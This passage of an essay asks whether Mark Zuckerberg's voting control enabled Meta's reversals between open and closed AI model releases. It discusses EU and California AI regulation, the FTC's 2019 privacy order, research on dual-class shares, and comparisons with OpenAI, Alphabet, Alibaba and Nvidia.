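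Muse Spark Open's training may also have exceeded the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token, so a model with 42 billion active parameters would reach the threshold after about 40 trillion tokens. Meta said it trained the Llama 4 models on more than 30 trillion tokens, and later reinforcement learning adds to the number of operations.

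The model would probably not qualify for the exemption in any case. The Commission's guidelines exclude licences that require some commercial users to obtain separate permission, and the Muse Model License requires this of large hosting companies. Muse Glimmer's Apache licence has no such requirement.

The Act is the only one of these laws that clearly lets a regulator stop a release. The Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Meta, 3% would have been about $4 billion even in 2023. A recall would have limited effect on weights people had already downloaded, so the power is most useful before publication. The power also covers only the European market, and Meta had already left Europeans out of the Llama 4 release while publishing everywhere else.

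In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary way of showing compliance with the EU's AI Act, citing legal uncertainty. The refusal did not exempt it from the Act. PPC Land reports that Meta did sign a separate code on labelling AI-generated content a year later, five days before the related rules took effect. Meta's April 2026 framework also follows the general-purpose code closely in places. Meta promises to revise the framework every twelve months, or sooner if it has reason to think that the rules or its compliance with them have been "materially undermined", which is almost exactly what the code's signatories commit to do.

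### California and the federal government

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives a company's own safety rules some legal force. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any major change within 30 days. They must also publish a report when they release a new model of that size, and tell the state about serious safety incidents.

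In 2025 the Center for AI Policy complained that nothing in American law made Meta keep to its framework. California's law partly addresses that complaint. The state's attorney general can sue if Meta makes a release that its own rules forbid. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, an amount Meta took in as revenue about every two and a half minutes in the third quarter of 2025. The law does not set the thresholds, so Meta can lawfully loosen its rules if it publishes the change and the reasons.

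The law may not cover Muse Spark Open as a model. Its limit is ten times the EU's, and by the same rough estimate the model would have to be trained on about 400 trillion tokens to reach it. The law is more likely to cover Muse Wonder, which is much larger. The limit is the same for open and closed models, and the law requires no permission for either.

No federal law required Meta to seek permission before publishing a model. In January 2025 the Biden administration imposed export controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models, but exempted weights that a developer had already published. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May. It later developed a process for examining advanced models before release, but Forlini (2026) reported in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that participation would be voluntary and only selected companies would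 know the details.

In July 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte proposed federal oversight of frontier AI development and deployment in a US House bill, the *FRONTIER Act*. Zuckerberg preferred close cooperation to what he called "a rigid process and review timeline". He suggested that companies give the government partly trained versions of new models, so that its engineers could find and fix weaknesses in important systems before the public gets access. Under this plan, officials would know about a dangerous model earlier but gain no power to stop its release.

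### The privacy order of 2019

The Federal Trade Commission has limited Zuckerberg's control of the company before. In 2019 it fined Facebook $5 billion and imposed a 20-year order that required the board to have a privacy committee of independent directors. An independent nominating committee would choose the members, and only a supermajority could remove them. The Commission said it wanted to end Zuckerberg's "unfettered control" over decisions about users' privacy.

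The order also required Zuckerberg personally, along with the company's privacy officers, to certify every quarter that Facebook was complying. A false certificate could bring civil or criminal penalties. An outside assessor had to examine the privacy programme every two years, and Facebook had to review the privacy risks of each new product before launching it. That review duty could apply to a model trained on users' posts, but it concerns their data and does not require or forbid publishing the model's weights.

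In May 2023 the Commission proposed going further by barring Meta from launching any new or changed product until the assessor confirmed in writing that its privacy programme fully complied with the order. If the plan had taken effect then, it might have delayed Llama 2, which came out two months later. Meta challenged the Commission in court.

Legal scholars disagree about how much such orders achieve. In *Monitoring Facebook*, Sale (2023) describes a "cycle of harm, apology, fine, repeat" and argues that Zuckerberg either will not or cannot limit himself. Sale writes that in a normal company, the board would set those limits through its internal controls. With its 2019 order, the Commission tried to impose some of those limits from outside, but it could demand the order only because Facebook had broken an earlier agreement.

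Meta has no comparable agreement with a regulator about releasing models. Zuckerberg set up the 2026 safety committee by choice, and he has not announced any rule that would stop him from using his votes to remove its members.

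## Did voting control make the reversals possible?

Zuckerberg's voting control was probably not necessary for any of the three reversals. He made each one with powers that any chief executive has, and AI developers without a controlling founder have changed course in similar ways. The votes mattered more for Meta's spending on AI, which he kept raising after investors objected. They may also have protected his job in late 2022, a few months before Meta released the first LLaMA.

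### The argument for founder control

Founders and investors often disagree about a plan before anyone can know whether it will work. When results are slow, investors cannot tell whether the plan needs more time or the founder is doing a bad job. Goshen and Hamdani (2016), in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision*, argue that founders want control mainly so they can keep pursuing the plan while investors doubt it. They use "idiosyncratic vision" to mean any strategy that a founder sincerely expects to beat the market return, but cannot prove to outsiders that it will. If the strategy succeeds, every shareholder gains in proportion to their shares.

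Goshen and Hamdani's main example is Henry Ford. Investors controlled his first car company and wanted to start selling at once, while Ford wanted to perfect the design. The investors eventually shut the company down. Investors in his second company replaced him, and it became Cadillac. These experiences explain why Ford insisted on keeping control of the third, the Ford Motor Company. Goshen and Hamdani acknowledge that the story doesn't prove that founders know best, since Cadillac also did well.

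*The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026), a survey of research on companies with two or more classes of shares, describes Chemmanur and Jiao's formal version of the argument. In their model, a founder chooses between a project that soon shows its quality and a more valuable one that looks worse at first. If each share carries one vote, poor early results can start a fight for control, which tempts the founder to choose the first project. Extra votes remove that temptation, but they also let a founder without talent make little effort.

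Goshen and Hamdani do not think dual-class shares are the best solution. In their comparison, a founder who owns most of a company's stock has as much freedom as one with extra votes, and investors face less risk because the founder bears most of the losses from his mistakes. Their theory therefore supports control by a founder with 60% of the shares better than it supports control by Zuckerberg, who has about 61% of the votes and 13.5% of the shares.

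Giving Llama away fits Goshen and Hamdani's idea of a vision fairly well, since its benefits to Meta were hard to measure and, by Zuckerberg's account, many investors did not understand it. The reversals fit less well, because the theory explains why a founder needs protection to persist with a plan. Google's founders used their control to persist. Goshen and Hamdani cite a letter in which the founders pointed out that Android, the phone software Google gives to manufacturers, took more than three years to reach its first handset and three more to become widely used. Zuckerberg had the votes to keep publishing his best models for much longer than he did, but he changed his mind, and Meta launched a closed flagship less than three years after Llama 2.

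### Why control may become more costly

Law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel, the best-known critics of permanent founder control, argued in 2017 that a founder's special skills matter most around the time a company goes public and less over time, while the founder's reasons for keeping control stay strong. In *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* (2019), they added that the danger grows as the founder's stake shrinks.

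The reasoning takes one line of arithmetic. Suppose a decision lowers the value of the company by L but brings the founder a private benefit worth B, such as prestige. A founder who owns a fraction s of the shares bears only that fraction of the loss, so he comes out ahead if

B > sL

Zuckerberg owns 13.5% of Meta's stock, so a decision that costs Meta $1 billion costs him $135 million. He holds 60.8% of the votes, and if that required 60.8% of the shares, the same decision would cost him $608 million. A hired chief executive usually owns even less than Zuckerberg but can be replaced by shareholders. Bebchuk and Kastiel define a "small-minority" controller as one with less than 15% of the stock, and they worry about this group because its members don't risk dismissal and don't bear most of the cost of their mistakes.

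Bebchuk had a professional connection to Meta, since he submitted an expert report in the lawsuit over Facebook's 2016 share plan. The argument also looks weaker when Zuckerberg's stake is measured in dollars rather than as a percentage. When Meta lost $214 billion of market value in October 2025, his part of the loss was about $29 billion on paper, and losses that large give him good reason to care about the share price.

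Zuckerberg would also get no obvious private benefit from keeping a model closed, though publishing one might bring him admiration among developers. The criticism applies more naturally to spending, because a founder may enjoy leading a race to build superintelligence, a benefit that shareholders such as pension funds don't get.

The law has recently moved in founders' favour. In *Controllers Unbound*, Bebchuk and Kastiel (2026) argue that Delaware has relaxed its limits on controlling shareholders to keep companies from incorporating elsewhere, and that this will hurt outside investors. A discussion of the change on the podcast *The Voice of Corporate Governance* used Zuckerberg as its example. Under Delaware's 2025 law, controllers would generally be able to distribute nonvoting shares and then sell their own, as he had tried to do in 2016. If Meta's October 2026 plan for such shares survives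 the lawsuit against it, he could cut his stake from 13.5% to about 12% without losing any votes.

### What studies of dual-class companies have found

Adams and Ferreira reviewed the evidence on dual-class shares in 2008 and again in 2026, and both times found it inconclusive on whether such shares raise or lower a company's value.

Many of the studies use Tobin's q, roughly a company's market value divided by the book value of its assets. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste matched 563 dual-class companies with single-class companies that had similar assets and profits and had gone public at about the same time in the same industry. At the end of the year they listed, average q was 3.20 for the dual-class companies and 2.81 for the others, a premium of about 14%. By the seventh year, the premium had become a discount of about 0.2 in q. Kim and Michaely found a similar pattern among 920 dual-class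 companies between 1971 and 2015. Young ones traded at a premium of about 9%, but as they aged they lost it, innovated less and became slower to invest in new opportunities.

Facebook went public in May 2012, more than eleven years before any of Meta's three reversals. On these averages, Meta had passed the age at which founder control appears to help. But the averages cannot show that the votes caused the change in value. Investors who admire a founder can accept the founder's extra votes and also bid up the share price, and their admiration tends to fade whether or not the founder has those votes.

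Masulis, Wang and Xie studied 503 dual-class companies, where insiders held on average 67% of the votes and 39% of the stock, a ratio of about 1.7. Where the gap between votes and ownership was wider, large capital investments added less to shareholder value, the stock market reacted worse to acquisitions, and chief executives earned more. Zuckerberg's ratio is about 4.5, so Meta is an extreme case and the pattern may not hold there. Adams and Ferreira add that the ratio also rises when insiders own less stock, so the harm may come from small stakes rather than from voting power.

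Extra votes seem to do little to keep chief executives in office. Aran, Broughman and Pollman compared each of 79 dual-class companies with two similar single-class ones. After the listing, the median chief executive lasted 5.6 years at the dual-class companies and 4.4 years at the others. Takeovers explained the whole gap, because other companies bought 32% of the single-class companies and only 16% of the dual-class ones. Apart from takeovers, chief executives left both groups at about the same rate, between 7% and 8% a year.

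Adams and Ferreira found a similar result in 3,290 companies that went public between 2000 and 2025. Over the ten years after listing, founders' expected time as chief executive differed by only seven weeks between the two kinds of company. Hardly anyone could afford to buy Meta, so the protection from takeovers found in the smaller study would have made little difference there.

None of these researchers studied decisions like the release of a model. Their work bears on Meta indirectly, by suggesting how likely an ordinary board would have been to dismiss Zuckerberg or refuse him money.

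### Three claims about Meta

People who say that Zuckerberg's control made the reversals possible could mean three things, and each would leave different evidence.

- Control was necessary. Without it, directors or shareholders would have stopped at least one reversal. In that case there should be signs that someone with authority over Zuckerberg objected, or good reason to think that an independent board would have.
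- Control protected the spending behind the reversals. Meta should then have gone on investing in AI when outside shareholders disliked it, and the models should have depended on that money.
- Control made the reversals faster or larger. Meta should then have moved sooner or further than developers without a controlling founder that faced similar pressures.

Zuckerberg had a majority of the votes before, during and after every reversal, so his control cannot explain why policy changed in July 2023 and not a year earlier, or why Meta closed its flagship and then partly reopened. The leak, the weak reception of Llama 4, the new AI leaders and the start of paid access all came during those years and explain the timing much better. His majority could still help explain why nobody stopped him, and without it the reversals might not have happened.

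### Was control necessary?

Of the reversals, the open release of Llama 2 in 2023 was the one an ordinary board would most likely have resisted. The first LLaMA had already worried Meta's lawyers and two senators, and cautious directors could have asked Zuckerberg to wait. But the known objectors inside Meta all worked for him, and Llama 2 put so little revenue at risk that directors had no urgent financial reason to step in.

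Directors who disagreed with Zuckerberg might still have given way. Adams and Ferreira describe a model by Jiang and Laux in which the board wants only what is good for shareholders and thinks the chief executive is wrong. In the model, overruling a chief executive with a strong vision weakens his incentive to do the job well, so the board may do better to let him follow a plan it considers mistaken. By this reasoning, even a fully independent board could have let Zuckerberg publish Llama.

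An ordinary board would have had even less reason to prevent Meta's move to closed models in 2025-26, because Llama 4 had disappointed developers and costs were rising. Shareholders who could outvote Zuckerberg might have demanded a closed flagship sooner. His voting control may have delayed this reversal, if it affected it at all, by letting him keep Llama open as long as he liked.

The partial reopening carried less commercial risk than Llama had, because Meta kept its best models closed. Safety would have been a board's main reason to object, and there is no public sign that a director raised it.

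### Did control protect the spending?

The case for this claim is stronger. After the share price fell in October 2025, Meta raised its AI spending further and stopped buying back shares. At a company with no controlling shareholder, these decisions could have attracted an activist investor, who buys a modest stake and campaigns for seats on the board. At Meta, an activist could campaign but could not win a seat without Zuckerberg's votes.

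Shareholders have accepted huge AI budgets at Amazon and Microsoft, which have no controlling shareholder and which both spent more on equipment than Meta did in 2025. But those companies rent much of their computing power to customers, so their investors could see some of the income it would bring. Meta had no comparable business, and its investors had to trust that AI would improve its apps and advertising. An independent board would probably have approved a large AI budget too, though perhaps not one that turned free cash flow negative.

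Money mattered more in some reversals than in others. The original LLaMA was cheap by Meta's standards, and Zuckerberg hardly needed the protection of voting control to pay for its successor. Meta's move to closed models in 2025-26 depended on much more money, which paid for the Scale AI deal and the new researchers and supported the company through a year without a new flagship model. In 2026 Meta could afford to give away Muse Spark 1.2 partly because it had paid for better models to sell.

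As Meta spent more on AI, it came under more pressure to earn money from its models. Zuckerberg's voting control may have contributed indirectly to the move to closed models by letting the company invest so much that giving away its best model looked wasteful.

### How other developers changed course

If Zuckerberg's voting control made Meta's reversals unusually fast or large, other developers should have changed their release policies more slowly or by less. Four of those developers have different owners from Meta and from one another.

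| Developer | Who holds the votes | How release policy moved |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive, has about 61% | Researchers only, then open flagships, then a closed flagship, then some smaller and older models opened |
| OpenAI | A nonprofit appoints the directors | Published GPT-2 in 2019, kept later flagships closed, published two open-weight models in August 2025 |
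| Alphabet (Google) | Founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin had just over half between them in 2025; the chief executive is a hired manager | Has kept its Gemini flagships closed and published smaller Gemma models since February 2024 |
| Alibaba | One vote a share, but a partnership of senior managers nominates most directors | Published many smaller Qwen models; opened its Max flagship in August 2026 and closed the next one in November |
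| Nvidia | One vote a share; founder and chief executive Jensen Huang owns about 3.5% | Has published the weights of its main Nemotron models, with no clear reversal |

OpenAI's record is the closest to Meta's. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has no voting control, yet the company went from open to closed and then partly back. In one week of August 2025, it published two open-weight models and launched GPT-5, a stronger closed model. Meta did much the same in October 2026, when it released Muse Spark Open three days after launching Muse Wonder. But OpenAI took five years to return to open weights, while Meta took about four months from the launch of Muse Spark.

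Alibaba moved faster than either. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* reports that the company kept Qwen3.6-Max-Preview and Qwen3.7-Max closed in 2026 while publishing less capable models, and that it began charging for its coding tool. In August it released Qwen3.8-Max with its weights, which PyTorchKR's *Qwen, 새로운 구조로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026) describes as a first for the Max series. On 16 November it launched Qwen4-Max without weights and promised to open smaller Qwen4 models later. Stan's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026) contrasts this with earlier Qwen flagships, but most of the Max models had also been closed. The August release was the exception, so Alibaba reversed its flagship policy twice in about three months.

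A fast change therefore doesn't require a founder with most of the votes. A large one doesn't either, since Qwen3.8-Max had 2.4 trillion parameters, about three times as many as Muse Spark Open, and was Alibaba's best model when it came out. Alibaba's ownership isn't ordinary, though. Goshen and Hamdani group it with dual-class companies because its managers have special power over the board. If shareholders reject a candidate nominated by Alibaba's partnership, the partnership can appoint someone else until the next annual meeting.

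Alphabet has the same kind of voting control as Meta but a very different policy. Shill (2023) contrasts Google, which two founders control, with Facebook, which "a single man" does. Page and Brin could elect Alphabet's whole board if they voted together. Google once gave Android away to phone makers, but it has never published a flagship Gemini model. Founder control evidently leaves founders free to choose either policy rather than pushing a company towards openness.

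Alphabet also differs from Meta in having a hired chief executive, which matters for a common defence of dual-class shares. An article in Fortune (2026) argued that a controlling shareholder can solve the old problem of large companies being run by hired managers who own no stock and whom nobody is strong enough to stop. This may describe Alphabet, where Page and Brin could have the chief executive replaced. At Meta, the controlling shareholder is also the chief executive, so he would have to hold himself to account.

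Some research supports the idea that powerful leaders bring larger changes. Adams, Almeida and Ferreira found in 2005 that chief executives affect their companies' results more when they are powerful, especially if they are founders. But their study measured power by factors such as founder status and job titles, which Zuckerberg would have had under any share structure.

### What five companies can show

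A company can reverse its release policy without a controlling founder, as OpenAI did. Openness doesn't require founder control either, since Nvidia publishes its models and its shares carry one vote each. But these cases don't show what Meta would have done under other owners.

The comparison also lacks the most useful case, a company with ordinary shares and scattered owners that published its flagship models, then closed them and then partly reopened. Nvidia has that kind of ownership but has not reversed, while OpenAI, which has reversed, answers to a nonprofit. With only five developers, we cannot separate the effect of ownership from that of their other differences.

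Business model is the most important of those differences. Nvidia earns most of its money from chips, and free models give people something to run on those chips. Meta earned nearly all of its money from advertising, so it lost few sales by giving Llama away. OpenAI sells access to its models, so it has a strong reason to keep the best ones closed. When Meta began to sell access in July 2026, it adopted much the same mix as OpenAI, with closed flagships and open secondary models. Business model doesn't explain everything, because Meta's leaders were discussing a closed flagship a year before they had a paid interface to protect.

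Competitive position only partly explains why developers open or close their models. A developer that is behind can win users by giving models away, while one that is ahead has more to lose. Llama 2 fits this pattern. Alibaba's decision in November fits it loosely: Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) reports that Qwen4-Max scored near the top of coding tests, but PyTorchKR found that it beat every rival on only 4 of 16 published tests. Muse Spark does not fit, because Meta closed its flagship when that model was mostly behind its rivals and began to publish weights again after it had improved.

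A successful chief executive may also get his way without controlling the votes. Hamdani and Kastiel (2023), in *Superstar CEOs and Corporate Law*, argue that directors and investors defer to a leader they think the company cannot replace. Even independent directors find it hard to challenge a strategy when everyone credits past success to one person's vision. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Superstar CEOs and the Limits of Fiduciary Law* (2025) cites the example of Huang, whose influence over Nvidia far exceeds his 3.5% stake.

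OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he soon returned after most of the staff and Microsoft, the company's lead investor, made clear that they preferred to work with him. The lesson, according to a commentary in Fortune (2024), is that a board should not dismiss its chief executive unless it is sure the dismissal will last.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Rethinking Control in American Corporate Governance* (2025) describes Delaware's courts as inconsistent about this kind of power, sometimes treating influential founders as controllers and sometimes deferring to them as ordinary executives. In a case about Tesla, Delaware judges treated Elon Musk as a controlling shareholder because of his importance to the company, though he held far less than half of the votes.

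Zuckerberg has been both a star and a controlling shareholder, so the two explanations are hard to separate. Hamdani and Kastiel think being a star often leads to having control, because founders obtain extra votes when a company goes public if investors already consider them indispensable. If so, the people most likely to have voting control are also the ones directors would be most likely to obey without it.

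### The best case for founder control

People who think Zuckerberg's votes were decisive can reply that a star's authority lasts only while investors believe in him, as Hamdani and Kastiel acknowledge. Voting control lasts through a bad year, and Meta had a very bad one just before it released LLaMA. By November 2022 its shares had fallen about three quarters from their 2021 peak, as investors tired of its spending on virtual reality. Altimeter Capital, an investment firm, publicly asked Meta to cut staff costs by at least a fifth and to invest less.

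If Meta's votes had been spread among many shareholders, Zuckerberg might have lost his job that winter, or kept it only by accepting supervision from new directors. Aran and colleagues estimated that poor performance causes well over half of chief executives' departures, so this is a realistic possibility. A successor might have listened to the lawyers and kept every later model closed. On this account, Zuckerberg's voting control was decisive because it kept in office a chief executive willing to publish Llama, even though he never had to use his votes to get a model released.

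This is the most persuasive argument that control mattered, but it depends on a long series of guesses. In November 2022, Zuckerberg responded to investors' anger by laying off thousands of people, which a chief executive without control might also have done. By July 2023, when Meta released Llama 2, its share price had more than tripled from its low. The price was near a record high in July 2025, when Meta's new AI leaders discussed making the flagship model closed. Both times, investors had enough confidence in Zuckerberg that he could have acted without the protection of his votes.

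Defenders can also argue that Meta's directors may have kept doubts about a release to themselves because any attempt to remove Zuckerberg would fail, whereas OpenAI's board had the power to remove Altman and tried to. But this argument requires a director who wanted to block a release and thought it worth a fight with Zuckerberg, and no such director is known.
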